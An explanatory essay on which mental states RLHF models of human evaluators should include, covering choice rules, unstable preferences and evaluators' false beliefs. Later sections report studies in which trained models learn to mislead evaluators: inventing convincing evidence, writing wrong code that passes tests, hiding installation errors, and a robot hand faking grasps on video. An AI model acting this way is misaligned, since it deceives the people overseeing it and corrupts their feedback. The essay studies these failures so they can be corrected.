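# Which mental states to include in AI alignment's models of the human evaluator

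## What a model of the human evaluator is and what it is for

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, or what is good for them. What people want is hard to write down as a rule, so many alignment methods learn it from judgements. Someone looks at what an AI did and reports whether it was good, or which of two attempts was better, and developers use the answers to train or test the AI. The person who answers is the *evaluator*. (Papers also use labeler, annotator and rater for the same role.)

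Such an answer is only indirect evidence of what the evaluator values. She may prefer one piece of work because it is better by her own standards, because she misread it, or because the other one irritated her. An *evaluator model* is a formal account of how her mental states produce the judgement. Developers need one to infer what she wanted from what she chose. Any method that infers values from human feedback contains such a model, even if nobody has written it down.

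### Training an AI from human comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks. They trained AIs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them a score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the one they preferred. They could also mark the two as equally good or impossible to compare. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds.

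A neural network, the *reward model*, then learned to score each clip so that the differences between scores predicted the contractors' choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the AI, by trial and error, to earn higher scores from the reward model. The AI's new behaviour supplied new clips, and the cycle repeated. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring formula for by hand. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

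For language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides its simplest form into four steps. Annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Developers combine the rankings if several people judged the same output. They then fit a reward model to the result and use it to tune the language model towards outputs that score well. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still depends on an assumption about what a comparison means.

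### The preference-only model

The usual view, the *preference-only model*, is that a comparison reveals what the evaluator values, with some random error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) provides clear terms for describing this model. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the AI did and what happened. The evaluator cares about certain *features* of a trajectory, and each feature has a *weight*, which is how much she likes it. The *return* is the trajectory's total value to her, calculated by multiplying the amount of each feature by its weight and adding the results.

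An evaluator might compare two reports that an AI wrote on the same question. She values correctness at 4 per point and clarity at 1 per point. Report A is correct and gets one point for correctness and one for clarity, so its value is 4 + 1 = 5. Report B is wrong but clearer and gets no points for correctness and two for clarity, so its value is 2.

Lang and Forré give three reasons not to simply ask her for these totals. She may see only part of the trajectory (the part she sees is the *observation*). She may lack the skill to tell how much of a feature is present, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. And she may not have access to her own weights as numbers. Comparisons help only with the third problem.

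To get from values to choices, the model needs a *choice rule*. The standard one is the logistic rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule or the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

With a gap of 3, an informed evaluator picks report A with probability 0.95. With a gap of 1 the probability is 0.73, and with no gap it is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know the rule as the binary logit. One can picture the evaluator as adding a random error to each value and choosing the higher total.

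Training runs this calculation in reverse, inferring the weights from the choices. Suppose evaluators with the same values pick A in 95 comparisons out of 100. By the rule, A is worth about 3 more to them than B. Weights of 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity would fit, but so would 5 and 2, or 3 and 0, because this pair of reports reveals only the difference between the weights. If another pair is equally correct but one report is a point clearer, and evaluators pick the clearer one 73 per cent of the time, then clarity is worth 1 per point and correctness must be worth 4. Comparisons cannot reveal the zero point, however many there are, because adding 10 to the value of every report changes none of the choices.

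The idea that one number can sum up a report rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, for instance that they cover every pair of options and never run in a circle. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* states that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one. A fitted score may still predict choices tolerably well, but it is no longer guaranteed to represent anyone's values. Pooling many evaluators further weakens the link between the score and people's values, because the result then depends on whom the developers sampled and how their method weighs disagreement.

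### What rides on the choice rule

The reverse calculation is only as accurate as the rule, and small changes to the rule can change the answer a lot. Christiano and colleagues amended the plain rule by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, the informed evaluator picks report A with probability 0.91, and the probability cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap in value. So the same record of 95 choices out of 100 implies a gap of 3 under the plain rule and an unlimited gap under the amended one.

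*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) identifies a problem that is harder to fix. A comparison can look close because the two options are about equally good, or because finding the better one takes careful checking of facts or distant consequences. The logistic rule infers a small gap in value in both cases. Suppose a hurried evaluator with the same weights picks report A only 60 per cent of the time. The rule turns this into a gap of 0.4, which, if clarity is still worth 1, puts correctness at 1.4 per point instead of 4. A developer who trusted that estimate would build an AI that gives too little weight to correctness. A model whose assumptions about judgement are false in this way is usually called *misspecified*.

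Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a developer cannot avoid the problem by assuming nothing and letting the data decide. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, her values and a "planner" that turns those values into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any values, some planner links the two, because a planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the values. More data will not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation.

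They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person values nothing and acts by fixed habit. And any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity with all the values reversed. In the running example, the counterpart is an evaluator who values correctness at −4 and clarity at −1, and who tends to choose the report she likes less. She also picks A 95 per cent of the time.

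The evaluator's choices do not rule out the perverse explanation. People dismiss it because of what they already assume about human beings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and connect the result to David Hume's point that no description of what is can, by itself, establish what ought to be. Their argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the rest, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity. The theorem also concerns the extreme case and does not establish how much harm a mildly wrong assumption does. The more ordinary danger is that two believable explanations can fit the same choices. An evaluator who keeps choosing the clearer report may value clarity for its own sake, or she may take clear writing as a sign that the content is right.

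### How alignment research defines its object

Research that infers human values mostly does not define what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Google Research, covers 94 papers on value alignment. The team started from four highly cited papers on learning from human feedback, gathered 576 later papers that cite them, and worked through these by citation count, dropping papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members scored each paper against a list of questions.

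They found that 79 per cent of the 94 papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82 per cent, while 9 per cent start from principles. About 90 per cent treat values as measurable, and 87 per cent use utility maximisation, training the AI to earn the highest expected score. Only 29 papers report how many people's judgements they used. Some replace human evaluators with another language model, but that model's judgements still have to be based on some account of what people want.

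The scorers agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles, but only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defines value, which is not far above chance. Their scoring therefore supports saying "most", but not a figure as exact as 79 per cent. The sample also favours this result, because papers that cite the founding works on learning from comparisons will tend to use comparisons. Even so, the preference-only model looks like the default in this literature. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the practice of defining values as preferences, traces it to rational choice theory.

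### Causing a judgement and justifying it

A richer evaluator model lets more of the mind into the formula:

judgement = f(preferences, beliefs, emotions) + noise

Preferences are the weights in the running example. Beliefs are what the evaluator takes to be true about the report, the AI's abilities or the world. Emotions are feelings directed at something, such as irritation at a pompous tone. A mood, which has no definite object, can also affect a judgement. The preference-only model is the special case in which the evaluator's beliefs are accurate and her feelings don't affect her judgement. The figure of 0.95 therefore holds for an *informed* evaluator. Someone with the same weights who wrongly believed that report B was correct would have good reason to choose it.

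Whether each of these states causes the judgement is a factual question. Experiments can investigate it by changing what the evaluator believes, while keeping the reports the same, and checking whether her choices change. Experiments on judgements cannot settle whether a state *should* count. A state that should count is a *ground for evaluation*, meaning that it bears on what is good for the person or what she wants, and does not merely affect her answer.

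Whether a mental state affects an evaluator's ratings is a separate question from whether an AI should take it into account. A bad night's sleep may lower all her ratings, but hardly anyone would want an AI to learn from it. She may not think about her wish to keep her medical history private while she compares two reports, but that wish should count if one of them discloses her history. Distress is a less clear case. If a report upsets a bereaved reader, her distress may distort her view of its accuracy, but it may also be part of what is wrong with the report.

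The model should include any state that affects the evaluator's judgements, even one that should not count. Developers can correct for a bad night's sleep, for example, only if the model includes it. Otherwise its effect ends up in the model's weights, and the AI learns to please tired people. Knowing the causes of judgements is enough if the model is used only for prediction. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses the linear, logistic form this way, to predict people's choices in new cases, including moral dilemmas. Training an AI to earn the predicted judgement is riskier, because training then rewards the AI for producing whatever sways the evaluator.

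A recorded choice does not show why the person made it. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) therefore collected explicit scoring criteria alongside people's rankings of answers to contested prompts, so that others could inspect why a crowd preferred one answer. This helps, though the reasons people give for a choice are not always what caused it.

Which mental states should count also depends on why the designers consulted the evaluators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. If evaluators merely extend the designers' judgement to new cases, their beliefs about what the designers want should count, but their own tastes should not. If they provide evidence on some matter of fact, their knowledge should count. If they have authority as a representative sample of the public, their preferences give the designers a reason to act even where the designers disagree. A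 single training set can mix all three roles, often unintentionally.

Someone building or assessing an evaluator model can take the decisions in order. The first is whether the evaluator's answers express preferences at all, which the standard method assumes, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. If they do, the next question is what the evaluator believes, first about what the AI did and then about its abilities and the world. Emotion comes after belief because many feelings depend on what a person believes has happened. Each added state makes the model more realistic but also gives it another way to explain the same choices, so the builder has to decide how many to include. The builder can judge which states could serve as grounds, and which of those should, only after making that decision. The last difficulty is that an AI in use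 can change the beliefs and preferences it is supposed to learn from.

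## Checking that the answers express preferences

Under the logistic rule, an evaluator who wavers between two reports must value them about equally. But she may have no view on them, or may have just formed one that would have been different if the question had been worded differently. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied both possibilities since the 1960s.

### Answers with no preference behind them

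A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse developed the idea using surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. If people had been changing their minds, more of them should have switched sides over four years than over two, but about the same number did.

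Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. If a share s of the public has a fixed opinion, the share who repeat their answer is s + (1 − s)/2. A repeat rate of 65 per cent then gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would be answering at random. Smith (1981) recounts in *Nonattitudes* that this model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, but fitted the other questions only roughly.

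Several political scientists reanalysed the data and attributed the varying answers to vague questions instead, which even a person with a steady opinion can answer inconsistently. Smith concluded that people probably fall on a continuum from having no attitude to having a firm one, but he found plenty of other evidence that people answer without having a view. When a survey explicitly offers "don't know", the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In Cincinnati, a third of respondents said they supported or opposed a law that did not exist.

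Such answers need not be random. In a national survey, more than a quarter of respondents gave opinions on two obscure pieces of legislation. Many of them wanted to curb inflation and assumed from the Monetary Control Act's name that it would do so, although it dealt with bank regulation. They would probably have given the same answer a month later.

Choosing between two reports is a more concrete task than judging housing policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that evaluators often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They expect stable preferences to be less common when evaluators judge harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support.

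### Preferences formed while answering

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering a question, and it depends on how the question is put. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people build a ranking of their options from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. In framing experiments, people chose differently when they read of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read of the equivalent 10 per cent mortality rate.

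The gambling result casts doubt on the assumption that comparisons and numerical scores measure the same preference. Which option ranks higher may depend on whether a developer asks for comparisons or scores.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly evaluators hold on to their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One, who had picked a cautious answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet.

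People who missed a swap may still have preferred the response they originally chose. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and some of their explanations still fitted their original choice. The experiment is better evidence that developers can't verify a preference by asking for reasons afterwards than that people had no preference.

Evaluators with firm preferences can also interpret the same question differently. Asked which report is more "helpful", one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for advice she can act on. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this *measurement non-invariance*. These three people might agree completely if asked about each quality separately, but their disagreement over which report is more "helpful" looks like a disagreement about values.

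### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds, each of which calls for a different response:

- A non-attitude carries no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it little weight.
- A constructed preference carries some, because it shows what the evaluator cares about when something draws her attention to it. Developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question.
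- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or an evaluator who did not read the text. The remedy is to fix the procedure or screen the evaluators.
- A genuine preference is fit for training, even if the person has not fully made up her mind.

They tried this on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The team classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the team counted as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called that preference constructed,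 because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The sorting depends as much on the content of the exchange as on the scores. The team called an inconsistency a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference the exchange might involve, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk in that category. The person who gave the greeting three different scores may have been careless, or may have been comparing it with other replies she had just seen.

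The 44 cases also do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear, because it was 20 per cent of similar pairs in the main analysis but 55 per cent in a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs.

### What each test needs and what it misses

It makes sense to test the answers themselves, because bad answers may barely lower a reward model's measured accuracy. Wu trained reward models on a standard dataset after reversing some of the choices. With 10 per cent reversed, the models' accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was a better warning sign. It halved when Wu had reversed about 16 per cent of the choices for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. But a developer with no clean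 dataset to compare with would not know that the gap had shrunk.

**Repeating items.** The developer shows the same person an item again, with her earlier answer hidden. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats, and placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250.

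In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called it much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern would fit weak preferences being less stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings of repeated pairs never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

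Repeating a question cannot separate a non-attitude from a constructed preference, since both can produce wavering answers. A repetition test also fails people who have really changed their minds, perhaps because of the AI. Nor does wavering always mean that someone has no view. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the parts differently. Both sets of labels followed much the same sequence, starting one step apart, so the change was not random. People can also pass a repetition test without understanding the question, as those who misunderstood the Monetary Control Act probably would.

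**Rewording.** This test needs two versions of an item, and someone has to judge that both ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found three such pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale. In 17 per cent of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In one pair, which asks how to find weaknesses in an app, about 22 per cent of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average rating only moved from 48 to 49. In another pair, which asks how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding more evaluators would cancel out the variation in the app pair but not the shift in the reactor pair. However, only one researcher judged whether the versions were equivalent, and some evaluators may have seen a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its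 automatic shutdown.

If different people see each version, rewording will not reveal random answers, because people who guess give about the same average answer to both. Showing both versions to the same person avoids this problem, but it costs more, and the person may notice the rewording.

Developers need to randomise which option comes first and record the order. If evaluators tend to choose the first option, this suggests that they are taking the first acceptable one instead of comparing the two. To find out whether a particular person does this, the developer has to show her the same pair in both orders. The averages don't reveal random answers that are unrelated to position, or answers that depend on wording.

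**Comparing groups.** A person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes all the tests above. To catch such differences in interpretation, developers need background information on the evaluators and several items that measure the same quality. They can then compare people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and look for an item that the groups still rate differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a related method to compare people with language models that rate hate speech. The models seemed to read severe criteria more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

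Group comparisons miss differences in interpretation within each group. When two groups differ on an item, the cause could be their values rather than their interpretation of it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 evaluators about how they understand the criteria.

### Removing inconsistent evaluators

To build PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

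inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of her ratings were drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means an evaluator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. The team then split the evaluators at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half.

The less consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one changes the overall average by half that gap, or between 6 and 7 points. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent evaluators.

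They also report that removal flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but the detailed results show a lower rate. In simulated panels of five people, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 per cent) flipped when only the more consistent half could vote. Another 11 flipped when only the less consistent half could vote, and the 18.6 per cent seems to combine the two. Some of these flips may also be close calls that almost any change of panel would reverse.

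A bigger problem is that the ratio also reflects real differences between prompts. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of very different severity, so someone who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a severe one at 90 gets a high ratio, although she may have a clear view, while someone who rates everything involving children at 95 looks very consistent. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since people who condemn a whole theme will have both higher averages and less variation within it. The results show that the choice of evaluators changes the labels, but not that the removed answers failed to express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

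### Whether removal discards real disagreement

In research on language data, *human label variation* means legitimate disagreement between the people who label an item, as opposed to mistakes such as misclicks or misread instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which evaluators disagreed on over 30 per cent of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

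Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate speech dataset in which people highlighted the words that justified their label. The highlighted words overlapped as much among people who chose different labels as among those who agreed. Those who disagreed were apparently looking at the same evidence but applying different thresholds. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites an earlier finding that disagreement over whether one sentence implies another persists as researchers collect more ratings.

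Evaluators' traits explain some of the disagreement in PluriHarms. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But these traits and the interactions between them explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings, which shows that the disagreement is not all noise but leaves most of it unexplained.

Disagreement between evaluators is a poor reason to remove any of them, because two people can contradict each other and each be consistent. In principle, removing only people who contradict themselves should preserve real disagreement. With the PluriHarms measure it would not, because the less consistent evaluators were also the more lenient ones, so removing them would exclude much of the lenient opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and similar traits hardly predict who is inconsistent,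 so removal would probably not eliminate a demographic group, though it could still eliminate a point of view.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a gentler option, a statistical model that uses evaluators' backgrounds to filter out unreliable answers while keeping disagreements that a whole group shares. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. It would presumably have more trouble with a minority view that doesn't follow any recorded background. Developers can also drop items instead of people, starting with greetings, and let evaluators answer "unsure". Many evaluators probably would, judging by surveys that offer a "don't know" option.

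### When a 75 per cent choice rate is a weak preference

Economists can answer much of this with random-utility models, the family that includes the logistic rule. In these models, people are supposed to waver. If an evaluator picks report A over report B 75 per cent of the time, she has a weak preference for A, equal to a utility gap of about 1.1 under the logistic rule. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to read a constructed preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

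The trouble is that a developer rarely sees one person choose many times. Usually the 75 per cent comes from many people who each answered once, and quite different groups can produce it:

| Who the evaluators are | Share choosing A | Share giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone weakly prefers A | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half guess | 75% | 75% |
| Three quarters firmly prefer A, one quarter firmly prefer B | 75% | 100% |

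The logistic rule infers the same gap of 1.1 in all three cases. This gap fairly describes the group in which everyone weakly prefers A. It greatly understates how much the others prefer A when half the people are guessing, and it misrepresents a real conflict as a mild consensus when a quarter firmly prefer B. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the three groups.

Even many answers from one person can mislead. Someone who has compared two reports and finds them equally good will pick each about half the time, and so will someone who has no view. The rule assigns both of them a gap of zero, but only the first person's answers express a judgment about the reports. If an evaluator always picks the report shown first, and A is shown first in 75 per cent of her comparisons, she will choose A 75 per cent of the time. The developer would then be training the AI on the order of the reports.

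Defenders of the standard approach can add terms to the model for each evaluator, each item and the order of presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, not just more parameters. Their objection is weakest for order effects, because a developer who has recorded the order can correct for them. It is much stronger for wording effects and non-attitudes, because no extra term can estimate the effect of wording if every prompt appears in only one version, or identify guessers if everyone answers each prompt only once. A richer model would need the same repeated and reworded items as the tests, and the most widely used preference datasets lack them.

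## Modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. People sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video this looked like a grasp. The training then rewarded the AI for putting the hand there.

These evaluators wanted the right thing but were wrong about what had happened. A preference-only model can't represent that mistake, so a developer using one would infer that they like seeing a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré, who recount the case, suggest interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed she saw. If a developer knows that she believed the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping.

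### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Mistakes like this need not cancel out, because training pushes the AI towards whatever earns approval, whether or not it is deserved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human evaluators. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes each and the option of running their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

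Training hardly made the outputs more correct, but people approved of them more often and made more mistakes:

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
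| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote. Lack of effort does not explain the result, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, against 540 before).

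Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training code cut passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from the text the model received. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward answers for being plausibly argued but not for being correct. When they reran one of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original.

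They did not repeat the human evaluations. When they kept the newer model and restored the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts can't fully explain the original result.

The critique casts doubt on whether a competently built training process would produce such outputs, but not on the finding that people approved of more wrong outputs from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. Even an occasional false belief can distort the inferred weights, so the case for modelling beliefs does not depend on the exact size of the effect.

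### The running example with a false belief

Suppose the evaluator in the running example cannot check either report. Report B's clear writing persuades her that it is correct with probability 0.9, while she gives report A a probability of 0.5. She still values correctness at 4 and clarity at 1, so the reports are worth this much to her:

A: 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3

B: 4 × 0.9 + 1 × 2 = 5.6

The gap is −2.6, so under the logistic rule she picks report A 7 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when she was informed.

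A developer who already knows that clarity is worth 1 to her can now try to infer the weight w of correctness. A preference-only model uses the reports' actual features. Report A has one more point of correctness and one less of clarity, so the equation is

w × (1 − 0) + 1 × (1 − 2) = −2.6

and w comes out as −1.6. An AI trained on that weight would earn more for false reports than for true ones. Collecting more choices would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

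A model that includes her beliefs replaces the actual correctness of each report with the correctness she believed in:

w × (0.5 − 0.9) + 1 × (1 − 2) = −2.6

This gives w = 4, which is the correct value. Her choices had seemed to show a preference for falsehood, but they now show that she cares a great deal about correctness.

One way for the developer to estimate the 0.5 and the 0.9 is to ask the evaluator, when she compares the reports, how likely each is to be correct. Wen and colleagues did something close to this by having evaluators report 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent confidence that an output was correct. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50 per cent.

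The calculation also requires the weight of clarity. As before, a second pair of reports can supply it, but now she must believe the two are equally likely to be correct, whether or not they are.

### Beliefs as probabilities over what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the general theory for evaluators who see only part of what the AI did. In its model, the evaluator sees an observation and assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced it. The apparent value of the observation is the average return of those trajectories, weighted by her probabilities. She then chooses between observations by the logistic rule, using apparent values in place of true ones. Standard RLHF does not model her beliefs about the trajectories, so it trains the AI to maximise apparent value.

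In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If a package does not appear in the log, either the assistant skipped it, or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. How the evaluator interprets the package's absence depends partly on what she thinks the assistant can do.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 (because it is harder to repair) and skipping the package 0. The installation succeeds half the time. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, so honesty is better. But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a silent log means a hidden failure rather than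 a skipped package, she values a silent log at 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. The attempt with hidden errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75, and training favours it. With these numbers, training would favour honesty only if she were more than 80 per cent sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which occurs when the AI's behaviour, compared with the best possible behaviour, both leads the evaluator to overestimate it more and appears more valuable as a result. The definition does not require the AI to intend anything. The other failure they define, *overjustification*, occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose the log is normally silent when an installation succeeds, but the evaluator takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print a long, detailed log, which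 corrects her underestimate but gives her output she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is simple bookkeeping. On average,

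apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The behaviour that training selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best behaviour. The evaluator must therefore either overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). The result also covers direct preference optimisation, because it depends on the same judgements. It even applies to events outside the AI's control. In one mathematical example, the AI learns to hide bad luck and to accept a loss in order to reveal good luck.

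A developer who knows the evaluator's probabilities can take them into account in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices in that case were not enough to fully determine what her values were.

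The remaining case failed for the same reason. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only how much she likes the two outcomes on average. A learning system could assign a very high value to success with the hiding command and a very low one to success without it, and still predict every choice correctly.

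### Beliefs about features

It is hard to believe that anyone assigns probabilities to every possible course of events in a complicated environment. Lang and Forré therefore replaced trajectories with features. Their model has two functions that a preference-only model treats as one:

- The *ontology* gives the amount of each feature that a trajectory actually contains. In the running example it gives report B 0 for correctness and 2 for clarity.
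- The *feature belief function* gives the amount of each feature that the evaluator believes to be there. It gives report B 0.9 and 2.

The return is the weights multiplied by the actual features, and the evaluator's judgement is the same weights multiplied by what she believes the features to be. This covers evaluators with a limited view as well as those who see everything but misjudge what is there.

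Lang and Forré then ask how much her judgements reveal about her values if the developer knows both functions and only the weights are missing. For most of the theory they assume that she can report a total score for each observation, which is easier to analyse than choices. Their answer is a formula for the *ambiguity*, the part of the return that no amount of feedback can settle:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

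E is the feature belief function written as a matrix, with a row for each observation and a column for each feature. Multiplying it by the weights gives her scores. Its kernel, ker(E), is the set of changes to the weights that leave every score the same. V contains the weights that the developer considers possible in advance. Λ, the ontology's matrix, converts weights into true values. So the formula calculates how much each change to the weights that her feedback cannot detect would alter the true value of what the AI does. An undetectable change is harmless if it leaves the true value of every trajectory the same.

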